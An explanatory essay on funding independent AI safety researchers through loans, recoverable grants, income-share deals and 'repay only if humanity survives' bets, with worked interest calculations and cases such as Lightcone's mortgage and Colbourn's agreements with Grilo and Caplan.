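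A few effective altruists have publicly described how loans between them turned out, though the borrowers weren't necessarily researchers. One person lent about $3,000 in total to two people and recovered less than $500. The larger loan was for education, and its borrower, whom a respected member of the movement had vouched for, couldn't find a job and repaid nothing. The other borrower, whom nobody had vouched for, repaid about a third. Another lender thought that such loans had worked out pretty well, and one borrower said that a student loan from a fellow effective altruist had probably made their current work possible. These accounts are too few to estimate a default rate from.

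### How much interest would a lender need?

Suppose a lender could earn a return *f* on the same money elsewhere over the term of the loan. The borrower has a chance *d* of defaulting, in which case the lender recovers a share *R* of the principal, the amount originally lent. Otherwise the borrower repays the principal plus interest at a rate *i*. For each dollar lent, the lender receives 1 + *i* with probability 1 − *d*, and *R* with probability *d*. The lender breaks even when the average equals what the dollar would have earned elsewhere:

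(1 − *d*)(1 + *i*) + *dR* = 1 + *f*

Solving for the interest rate gives:

*i* = (1 + *f* − *dR*) / (1 − *d*) − 1

A lender who could earn 5% elsewhere would need to charge 50% interest (1.05 / 0.7 − 1) to expect the same return from a borrower with a 30% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The table shows how this rate changes with the risk of default, assuming the same 5% return elsewhere.

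| Chance of default | Share recovered after a default | Break-even interest | Repayment due on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 17% | $11,667 |
| 30% | None | 50% | $15,000 |
| 30% | One third | 36% | $13,571 |
| 30% | Three quarters | 18% | $11,786 |
| 50% | None | 110% | $21,000 |

These rates cover the whole loan. A two-year loan with the same 30% chance of default would require 57.5% interest in total, or about 25.5% a year. The reader who preferred investing in AI was in effect arguing for a higher *f*. A lender who expected 20% from AI shares would have to charge 71% instead of 50%.

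Few researchers could pay such high rates, and charging those rates would make default more likely. Someone who needs $10,000 and has good prospects would look elsewhere before agreeing to repay $15,000 a year later, so the people who accept would tend to be riskier than the lender assumed. The larger debt would also be harder to repay. Such rates can also be illegal. New York, for example, generally caps interest on personal loans at 16% a year.

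Friends often charge no interest. On a $10,000 loan with a 30% chance of default, they would get back $7,000 on average, compared with $10,500 from investing the money. The loan therefore includes a gift worth about $3,500. A friend may be willing to make that gift because they value the research or the borrower, and may also know the borrower is more reliable than a stranger would assume. One effective altruist wrote that they would happily make an interest-free loan to a friend but would hesitate with someone they didn't know.

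The friend risks the friendship as well as the money. A borrower who is behind on payments may start avoiding the lender, and a lender may resent seeing the borrower spend money on a holiday. If they work in the same field, the lender may later have to review the borrower's grant application. An open gift of $3,500 would avoid these problems, although it wouldn't cover ten months of rent.

### A strong claim: Lightcone's $20 million loan

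A lender can charge much less interest if it can take something valuable after a default. In early November 2022, a week before FTX's bankruptcy, Lightcone bought the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. Slimrock Investments, a company belonging to Jaan Tallinn, lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation. It received a deed of trust over the property, which lets a lender take or sell the property if the borrower stops paying.

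Lightcone pays about $1 million a year in interest on its $20 million mortgage, a rate of 5%. A June 2026 LessWrong post, quoted by the pseudonymous critic CinnasVerses, describes the mortgage as interest-only, which would mean these payments don't reduce the amount Lightcone owes.

Habryka guessed that buyers who didn't want to run a conference venue might pay only about $15 million for the property, which would still cover 75% of the loan. If Slimrock could earn 4% elsewhere, charging 5% interest would be enough as long as the chance of default in a given year was below about 3%. Without the property as security, that chance would have to be below 1%.

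Slimrock has a strong legal claim but seems to have been patient, since Lightcone paid its 2024 interest in 2025. A bank might have been less willing to wait. Forcing a sale would damage a project that Tallinn has supported for years.

CinnasVerses objected that people who donate to Lightcone are partly paying its lender. The accounts support this. In 2025 Lighthaven earned $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, including that year's interest. Without the interest, it would have had a surplus of $600,000. But the loan also let Lightcone buy a campus it couldn't otherwise have afforded. CinnasVerses also speculated that Tallinn may be getting tax deductions for donations to a charity that then pays him interest.

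In his 2023 appeal, Habryka told donors that he expected interest and the property's upkeep to cost about $1.7 million over the following year, compared with $1.5 million for core salaries. If Lightcone ran very short of money, it would first rent out more of the property, and in the worst case it would default and sell. He admitted that new donations would do more to keep Lightcone in existence than to pay for particular programmes. A lone researcher rarely owns anything that could secure a loan, but can be just as open about how much of a donation would go towards old debts.

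### A weak claim: the Long-Term Future Fund's recoverable grants

In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants worth $1.65 million and expected to get up to $220,000 back from two of them. David Krueger received $200,000 for a new AI safety group at the University of Cambridge, and the fund hoped to recover $120,000 of it. Po-Shen Loh received $100,000 for NOVID, an app that warned people when an infection was approaching through their network of contacts, and the fund hoped to recover all of it. Krueger had a university post and Loh was running a company's project, so neither was an independent researcher in the sense used here.

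The Long-Term Future Fund expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support both Krueger's and Loh's projects later, and arranged to receive part of that money. Krueger and Loh themselves owed it nothing. The first $120,000 of any later award for Krueger's project would go to the Long-Term Future Fund. Loh's project, NOVID, would keep the first $100,000 of any award, and the Long-Term Future Fund would receive the next $100,000.

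| Later award | Returned from Krueger's award | Returned from Loh's award |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| $500,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |

NOVID needed a commitment within weeks, and funders better suited to the project would have taken months to decide. The arrangement let the Long-Term Future Fund pay early, while the larger funder would probably cover the cost in the end. If the larger funder had turned NOVID down, Loh would have kept the $100,000.

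The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million for Krueger's group and a total of $388,000 for Expii, Loh's company. If the Expii award counted as support for NOVID, both were large enough for the Long-Term Future Fund to recover the full $220,000. The announcement also lists $675,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, but it describes this as general support and doesn't connect it to either grant, so it is unclear whether the fund recovered the $220,000.

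An independent researcher waiting for a large funder's decision could ask a smaller funder for a recoverable grant. If the large grant never came, the smaller funder would take the loss. This would be much safer for the researcher than a bridge loan, which covers a borrower's costs until expected money arrives. Someone who borrowed $50,000 against a recommended grant would still owe it if the funder withdrew the grant, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with John Wentworth.

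A funder can also limit its losses by paying in stages. When Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 for a year's research on practical ways to improve people's safety and productivity, the committee offered $53,000, with the other half to follow after six months if his progress report was satisfactory. If the project went badly, the funders would save half the money and Jacobson wouldn't be in debt.

### Five ways to repay

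Suppose a researcher receives $30,000. The table shows what they would repay over the next five years, ignoring interest, under five kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Research at $40,000 a year | Company job at $200,000 a year | No income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instalments of $6,000 a year | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 due, so default is likely |
| 5% of income for five years | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
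| 10% of income above $50,000, until repaid | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Loan forgiven after five years of research | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 due, unless unpaid research counts |
| Grant recoverable from later research grants | Up to $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

Fixed instalments are simple, but they are hardest to pay when the borrower earns least. A researcher who earns $40,000 and spends $36,000 has $4,000 left before tax, so the $6,000 instalment would force them to cut spending or find extra work.

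In an income-share agreement, the recipient pays a percentage of later earnings instead of a fixed amount. The founders of Upstart, which offered these agreements, told Econlib that ordinary debt greatly increases young people's financial risk. Sharing income reduces that risk, but people who expect a $200,000 salary would rather repay $30,000 on a loan than $50,000 through income sharing, so the agreements may attract mostly people who expect to earn little. Upstart later switched to ordinary loans. Under income sharing, the lender profits when a researcher takes a better-paid job, even if the researcher does less useful research there.

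Graduates with British student loans typically repay 9% of what they earn above a threshold, and the government writes off any remaining debt after a set number of years. A private lender using a similar rule would lose money on most people who stayed in low-paid research. The rule makes sense mainly for donors who would have been happy to give those people grants, and who want money back only from the ones who later earn well.

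Some effective altruists have discussed student loans that borrowers could partly pay off by doing valuable work for less than they could earn elsewhere. A funder would have to agree in advance to repay the lender for borrowers who did such work. Someone would also have to judge whether the work was valuable enough, perhaps ten years after the loan. If the judge's standards changed, a researcher could still owe $30,000 after doing work that everyone had approved of when it began. In the US, forgiven debt can also count as taxable income.

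Recovering the money from later grants protects a researcher who never gets one, but it can penalise those who stay in the field. If a researcher's next grant is $40,000 and the first $30,000 goes to the earlier funder, they have $10,000 to live on. Krueger didn't face this problem because his later award was far larger than the sum to be recovered. Taking a tenth or a fifth of each later grant would be fairer to an individual. A lender can also make repayment depend on something unrelated to the borrower, such as whether humanity survives.

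### Would debt push researchers towards company salaries?

Economists have studied this question in other careers. Erica Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, analysed an experiment at New York University's law school with students interested in public-interest law. The school assigned each student by lottery to one of two kinds of financial aid. Some students borrowed for tuition, and the school promised to help repay the loans if they took public-interest jobs. The school paid tuition for the rest, who had to repay it if they took other jobs.

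The two kinds of aid were worth the same amount for any given career, but students whose tuition the school had paid were at least a third more likely to start out in public-interest law. The most likely explanation is that people dislike being in debt even when they expect someone else to pay it off. The type of aid also affected who enrolled, so some of these students may already have planned on public-interest law when they arrived.

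The two offers closely resemble a loan that the lender forgives if the researcher stays in the field and a grant that the researcher repays if they leave. Field's result suggests that a funder who wants people to stay should choose the grant, although both cost the same on paper. BlueDot's career transition grants are a milder version, in which people who take a full-time job return only the unspent money.

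In *Constrained after College* (2011), Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse studied a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. They estimated that an extra $10,000 of debt made graduates about five or six percentage points less likely to take jobs in areas such as government, education and non-profits, and raised their starting salaries by about $2,000. They also found some evidence that graduates with more debt gave less to the university and were more likely to break donation pledges they had made as students. This counts against the Taiwanese student's proposal, in which a borrower repays a large loan and then donates.

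Both studies followed students at selective American universities, so the size of the effect may differ for AI safety researchers. Some researchers care so much about their work that $30,000 of debt wouldn't change their plans. But the temptation to leave for a better-paid job is larger, because an AI company may pay several times what an independent researcher earns. In the example, a researcher earning $200,000 at a company could repay the whole debt within a year. Fixed repayments would probably lead at least some researchers to take such a job sooner.

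A lender who values safety work inside the companies might be pleased with this outcome. But the Long-Term Future Fund wanted researchers who could criticise the companies freely, and putting them in debt would have defeated that purpose.

A lack of credit can also keep people out of research. One effective altruist in Britain described spending several years in minimum-wage jobs to pay for degrees, and interrupting a master's course partly for lack of money. They thought a loan of £3,000 to £10,000 would have given them a couple more years of useful work. A small loan for a defined gap, with a likely source of repayment, can therefore help someone stay in the field. Someone who borrows for years of open-ended research is much more likely to end up looking for the highest salary. When Toby Bonvoisin's offer of a doctoral place at Oxford came too late for other funding, the Long-Term Future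 Fund gave him $18,000 for seven months so that he wouldn't have to borrow or postpone his studies.

### What to write down, and whom to tell

Even friends should agree in writing on the amount, the interest, the repayment dates, where the borrower expects to get the money to repay the loan, and what happens if the borrower becomes ill or can't find work. A borrower may find it awkward to ask for a hardship clause, because it can sound like planning to default, so a considerate lender would suggest one. If repayment depends on income, the agreement has to define income, because a researcher who spends $20,000 of a $50,000 grant on computing has at most $30,000 left to live on.

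A written agreement also prevents arguments about whether the money was a gift. In the US, a private lender can often deduct a genuine loan that has become worthless, but not a gift to a friend. The lender needs evidence that both sides expected repayment.

The borrower should tell each new lender about existing debts. Suppose a researcher can save $12,000 a year and borrows $10,000 from each of four friends, promising to repay each of them within a year. Any one of these loans would be fairly safe alone, but together they come to $40,000. Each friend has estimated the chance of default without knowing about the other loans. If they knew, they could agree on smaller loans or spread the repayments over four years.

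Grantmakers also need to know if part of a living stipend would repay earlier loans. They may refuse to fund that, just as funders were reluctant to help Lightcone return FTX money, but it is better to find out before signing.

### Default in a small community

Most personal loans are too small to be worth a lawsuit, so lenders rely on borrowers wanting to keep a good reputation. Buchak, a researcher at the University of Chicago, studied loans between strangers on Reddit, which were unlikely to end up in court. One user asked for $100 for groceries and travel to work and offered to repay $110. A lender making many such loans would break even, before counting what the money could have earned elsewhere, if one borrower in eleven repaid nothing.

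Buchak found that lending of this kind could work if people dealt with each other repeatedly, had reliable information about who had repaid, and had to put in some effort or money to join. Without the last condition, a borrower could default and come back under a new name.

AI safety researchers meet two of these conditions. They work with the same few hundred people for years, and a good reputation takes a long time to build. But lenders have little information about who repays, because personal loans are usually private. The lender who recovered less than $500 of $3,000 didn't name the borrowers, so the next lender would have learned nothing about them. The person who vouched for the first borrower lost no money. A lender who relies on a reference could ask the referee to cover part of any loss, which would show how confident the referee is in the borrower.

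Publishing borrowers' names would improve the information available, but it could punish default far too harshly. In a field with a dozen or so important funders, a researcher who publicly defaulted on $5,000 might lose grants worth many times that, even if the cause was illness. Fear of this could lead borrowers to hide their difficulties until it was too late to reschedule the payments. Publishing names would also give a lender a great deal of power over a borrower who wanted to criticise the lender's work.

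Lenders can reduce this danger by treating someone who can't pay differently from someone who won't. A borrower who reports a problem early and shares their accounts could get more time, or have part of the debt turned into a gift. If another lender later asks for a reference, the first lender could then say that the borrower was honest about a loan that went wrong, which is more useful than knowing only that they defaulted.

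## Repayment only if humanity survives: the Colbourn agreements

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years may want to borrow money because, if they are right, they will never have to repay it, and in the meantime they can spend it on trying to prevent the disaster. Someone who disagrees should be happy to lend to them at a good rate of interest. Greg Colbourn, an investor who is very worried about AI, has made at least three agreements of this kind since 2024.

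### A bet in which the optimist pays first

A pessimist has no reason to make a simple bet on the end of the world, because they can't collect if they win. Garett Jones, an economist writing on Econlib (2012), suggested that the optimist should pay at the start. He called this "uninsurance", since the pessimist receives the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones thought a pessimist who received $1 might owe $2 after 12 years if they put up property as collateral, or perhaps $4 if they didn't. Those amounts imply annual interest of about 6% and 12%. He expected the pessimist's main difficulty to be convincing anyone that they would repay.

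Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. If Caplan dies first, his heirs can collect. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

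Caplan saw this mainly as a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. In the comments on his post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how worried he was about AI. A third reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle the bet.

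Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer too much about his beliefs from his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's record to keep the world from ending. One reader described his own bet with Yudkowsky, which tests the disagreement more directly. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without human goals and the world survived. Caplan also wins if such an AI takes longer to arrive.

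### €10,000 for PauseAI

The 2024 agreement was a hundred times larger. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) reported giving €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development of the most powerful AI systems. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The amount rises with US consumer prices from April 2024, so if prices go up by 12%, Colbourn will owe €22,400. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organisation to receive it. If he dies without choosing, it goes to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

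Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to the Long-Term Future Fund but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause, and he hoped to end up with more money for it. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring disaster.

Doubling in 3.67 years, the period Grilo used, amounts to a return of about 21% a year after inflation. Grilo expected shares to return 5% a year, which would turn €10,000 into €11,960 over the same period. He would therefore break even if he received about 60% of the €20,000, or had a 60% chance of receiving all of it. He expected 90%, and calculated that the bet would add about €8,000 to his donations. He did not subtract the €1,960 he would have expected to earn from shares, and doing so reduces the gain to about €6,000.

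Colbourn's expected cost depends on how likely he thinks extinction is. The table gives amounts in 2024 money, assuming he always pays what he owes. For comparison, the last column shows an ordinary €10,000 loan at 10% interest, with inflation at 3%.

| Chance of extinction before 2028 | Expected repayment to Grilo | Expected cost beyond the €10,000 | Expected repayment on a 10% loan |
|---|---|---|---|
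| 0% | €20,000 | €10,000 | €12,700 |
| 10% | €18,000 | €8,000 | €11,500 |
| 25% | €15,000 | €5,000 | €9,500 |
| 45% | €11,000 | €1,000 | €7,000 |
| 50% | €10,000 | €0 | €6,400 |
| 60% | €8,000 | −€2,000 | €5,100 |
| 90% | €2,000 | −€8,000 | €1,300 |

According to Grilo, Colbourn's median estimate for the date of extinction was slightly after January 2028. That puts him close to the 45% row, with a small expected loss. Colbourn had wanted a five-year term, which would have made extinction before repayment more likely, but he accepted a shorter one to get a first large bet made. The small loss didn't trouble him because he also thought $10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027.

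### If a researcher received the money

The €10,000 paid for advocacy, and PauseAI owes nothing. Colbourn promised the repayment and is responsible for making it. The same arrangement could fund an independent researcher: a donor would pay the researcher, and a backer would promise to repay the donor. The researcher could treat the money much like a gift, with no debt and no reason to favour work that pays.

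The agreement would be much harsher if the researcher made the promise. They would receive €10,000, enough to live on for four months at €2,500 a month, and owe €20,000, or eight months' living costs. Someone earning €30,000 a year would have to save about €5,450 every year, before tax. They would be excused from repaying only if everyone had died, so in practice they would have an ordinary debt at a very high interest rate.

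The condition does have one advantage over those in most recoverable grants, because nobody has to judge whether a paper was good enough or a project earned money. It is met as long as anyone is alive to check.

### Would an ordinary loan be cheaper?

Commenting on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet even given his own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Extinction would cancel that debt too, because no lender would be left to collect it. The loan is therefore cheaper whatever Colbourn believes about the risk, and it costs about 36% less than the bet in every row of the table.

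Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI 2027 forecast, had argued in *How can I bet on short timelines* that money was useful to him only until AI passed a point of no return. He therefore preferred a low-interest loan to a bet at any odds, even one that paid him in advance. *Doom loans* reaches a similar conclusion from the payments alone. Receiving $100 now and paying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end.

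Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him. He owned property and other investments, but his income was small and irregular, and he had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he would risk losing his collateral.

This answer is convincing for bank loans but less so for loans against cryptocurrency. Even at 15% interest throughout, Colbourn would have owed about €15,000 in 2024 money. With 3% inflation, the rate would have had to average about 24% for the loan to cost as much as the bet. Some of the difference compensates Grilo for the risk of lending without collateral, which a crypto lender would hold. But Grilo expected to receive 90% of what was owed, and a lender with that expectation would break even on a promise of about €13,300. Several readers offered to lend to Colbourn on similar terms,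 one of them up to six figures, which also suggests that he was offering too much.

Most independent researchers would have the same trouble borrowing from a bank, because their income is irregular too. Few have cryptocurrency to borrow against instead.

### Money the borrower can't touch

A lender would feel safer if Colbourn set aside the money for repayment. According to people who had read the exchange, Yudkowsky objected on X that Colbourn would then gain nothing financially. He would have to set aside €20,000 that he couldn't spend in order to get €10,000 to PauseAI now. If AI killed everyone, he would never use that money, and if it didn't, the money would go to Grilo. He could instead give PauseAI €10,000 of his own and still have the other €10,000 to spend.

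Colbourn replied that he would get back any collateral beyond the debt. He also planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term, because he thought humanity had a roughly even chance of surviving the next five years. He could therefore use those savings to back his promise at little extra cost.

That doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, since Colbourn could have given some of those savings to PauseAI directly. The argument is stronger if the savings grow quickly. Colbourn expected his risky investments to return more than 200% if humanity survived. At that rate, €10,000 left invested would become €30,000, enough to pay Grilo and keep some. But one reader observed that a person who borrows for this reason is betting on high investment returns rather than on doom.

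The objection is also weaker for a house, because the owner can live in it while it secures the debt. A commenter made this point in *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 discussion of Jones's proposal. Locking up cash has no such benefit, so a researcher who already has €20,000 in the bank would do better to live on it than to use it as security for €10,000.

### Why a pessimist might not repay

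A borrower who doesn't lock the money up may spend it and be unable to repay the lender. In the 2012 discussion, one reader imagined a borrower, Alice, who spends everything before the date she expects the world to end. She then can't repay, so a sensible lender would have refused her the loan. Someone replied that Alice could still use her skills to earn money and pay off the debt, although bankruptcy might let her escape it.

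An altruistic borrower may be tempted for a different reason. One of Grilo's readers argued that someone who was nearly certain of doom and thought more money might prevent it would be crazy not to spend everything and worry about their reputation later. The reader didn't expect doom and was considering such bets as the lender, but was wary because it seemed irrational for any borrower to accept them in good faith.

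Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60%, and said he would repay even if he thought it was over 90%. He believed the danger from AI comes from people who sacrifice the common good for short-term gain, and he didn't want to act like them. He also valued his reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo expected the world to look much the same in 2027, so he didn't think Colbourn would become worried enough to default.

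Colbourn's promise is credible mainly because he thinks humanity has a large chance of surviving and he can easily afford the debt. He expected to be worth between about $500,000 and $100 million in 2027. But lenders should trust borrowers less the more certain they are of extinction, and the most certain borrowers have the most to gain from these bets. A borrower is also more likely to default if AI looks more threatening as the payment date approaches, because they will then see better uses for the money. Grilo's confidence that little would change is the least convincing part of his case.

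### Ways to secure the payment

Colbourn considered several kinds of security while discussing agreements of a similar size with a couple of other people.

| Method | How it protects the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Everyone can learn of a default | It means little to someone who expects no future |
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the date | The borrower can't use it, and both sides must trust the holder |
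| A house | The lender can claim part of its value | Mortgage rules may apply, and other lenders may come first |
| Cryptocurrency | Software holds it and pays automatically | Prices can collapse, so the borrower must lock up far more than the debt |
| Payment to charities | The borrower never handles the original money | The lender still has no claim on the borrower's property |

Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, but recognised that strangers might not accept his word. Relying on reputation has no setup costs and can secure quite large bets. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), five people staked a combined $300,000 on whether US income per person would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and agreed to rely on honour rather than escrow. Nobody paid in advance, so the winners risk only missing out on their winnings, whereas a lender in Grilo's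 position has already handed over €10,000.

Colbourn offered as security a house in Manchester that he rented to visitors. Someone who had consulted a lawyer then told him that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. A commenter with some knowledge of the law suggested treating the bet as a plain loan secured by a mortgage, since human extinction would end all debts anyway. That might avoid the rules on gambling, but the lender would have to follow the formalities for mortgages, and a court might find the interest illegally high. Legal advice could easily cost more than Grilo stood to gain from a €10,000 bet.

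Using cryptocurrency as collateral avoids the courts but ties up a lot of money. If its price might halve, a borrower has to lock up €40,000 to guarantee a payment of €20,000, which strengthens Yudkowsky's objection.

Grilo knew that his €10,000 would go to PauseAI rather than to a holiday, and he took Colbourn's altruistic motive as a sign that he would repay. Colbourn agreed that donating the money made trust easier. A researcher could offer similar reassurance by having a fiscal sponsor receive the money and pay it out monthly. Neither arrangement gives the lender anything to seize after a default, so for a researcher without assets, the best security is probably a guarantee from a wealthier supporter.

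### Paying extra to be believed

Colbourn's other defence was that a bank loan wouldn't have attracted attention. He wanted to show that he was serious about AI risk, and to challenge people who dismissed it to put up their own money. He would count the bet as a success if even one reader became as worried as he was. One commenter agreed that a public bet was much better advocacy than a loan.

If humanity survives, this publicity will have cost Colbourn the roughly €5,000 to €7,300, in 2024 money, that he would have saved by taking a crypto loan instead. That may be a reasonable price for a campaigner. Another reader thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a factual judgement when its real purpose was to promote a cause, because others would misread the odds. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, citing the chance of extinction and the returns he hoped for on his investments.

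The reader's concern is justified, because the terms of the bet are very weak evidence of what either man believes. Readers learned more from the probabilities the two men published. Someone who needed cash urgently, or expected cryptocurrency to triple, might take Colbourn's side without fearing AI. Someone who put the chance of extinction before 2028 at 35% could take Grilo's side and still expect to beat the 5% return on shares, provided they trusted Colbourn completely.

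Colbourn had also hoped to bet against someone who favours building AI as fast as possible, and thought that a bet with a fellow effective altruist sent a weaker signal. Such publicity would be less useful to researchers than to a campaigner, because a promise to pay €20,000 shows a funder that they are worried about AI but is no evidence that they are good at studying it.

### A deed with two payments

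In March 2025 another donor announced a $5,000 gift to PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Colbourn had chosen. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, either to the donor or to a charity the donor picks. Both amounts rise with inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due.

The new threshold shifts the risk of a disaster that some people survive from Colbourn to this donor. If AI killed seven and a half billion people and Colbourn lived, he would still owe Grilo €20,000 but would owe the donor nothing.

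The payments total 1.5 times the gift, compared with twice in Grilo's case. The donor described the odds as less favourable than Grilo's. But the first payment comes much sooner, so the return is still about 21% a year after inflation. Splitting the repayment also reduces the donor's risk. If the first instalment arrives, a donor who could otherwise earn 5% needs only about a 54% chance of receiving the second to break even. If the first doesn't arrive, the donor would end up worse off than if they had invested in shares, even if the second is paid in full.

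The two sides wrote their agreement as a conditional gift deed rather than a bet. A deed is a formal signed document, and in English law it can make a promise of money binding even if the person promising receives nothing in return. The donor published a template for others to copy, but cautioned that it didn't guarantee enforcement. They had chosen it because it was easy to obtain, not because it was the strongest option in court.

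The template's wording also differs from the signed agreement's, so outsiders can't check whether the signed deed meets the formal requirements. A court could still treat the deed as a loan or a wager, whatever its title. Even if the deed is valid, suing over $3,125 would rarely be worthwhile, especially if the two sides live in different countries. The deed is probably more useful for making the terms clear than for enforcing payment.

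The first instalment has fallen due, but no public record shows whether Colbourn paid it. People seldom announce private payments, so the lack of a record isn't evidence of a default. Publishing a receipt would help Colbourn by giving future lenders their first real evidence that he repays these debts. Grilo won't find out until January 2028 whether Colbourn pays.

One reader offered to make the same agreement for $2,500. They disliked the word "wager" and preferred to see it as a trade of donations that benefits each person's favourite charity. Colbourn was looking for sums of $10,000 to $250,000, preferably for about five years, and from people who wouldn't otherwise give to causes like his. The donor suggested that future agreements could promise the value of a set number of shares instead of a fixed sum. That would protect a lender if AI caused share prices to rise sharply without killing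 anyone.

### Caplan's second bet

Colbourn had been trying to interest Caplan in a bet since at least 2024. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan would double his money in under four years, a return of more than 19% a year, whereas his bet with Yudkowsky takes 13 years to do the same.

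Caplan thought this deal was much better for him than the first. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. Pessimists might well think extinction by 2030 more likely than they did in 2017, but they would also be paying about four times as much interest per year, and they could still get a cheaper loan elsewhere. The stakes are also small enough for both men to treat the money as the cost of a public argument.

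Caplan added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He wrote that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make a similar argument, but suggest that people who think financial markets are underestimating AI could borrow cheaply now and spend the money on AI safety.

Caplan's test is unfair to anyone who is unsure whether humanity will survive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% also has a 50% chance, by their own estimate, of spending the following decade in debt, and may care more about preventing extinction than about enjoying the time before it. They also need a willing lender. Colbourn offered on X to borrow up to $250,000 on terms like Grilo's, and after nearly a year one person had accepted, for about $30.
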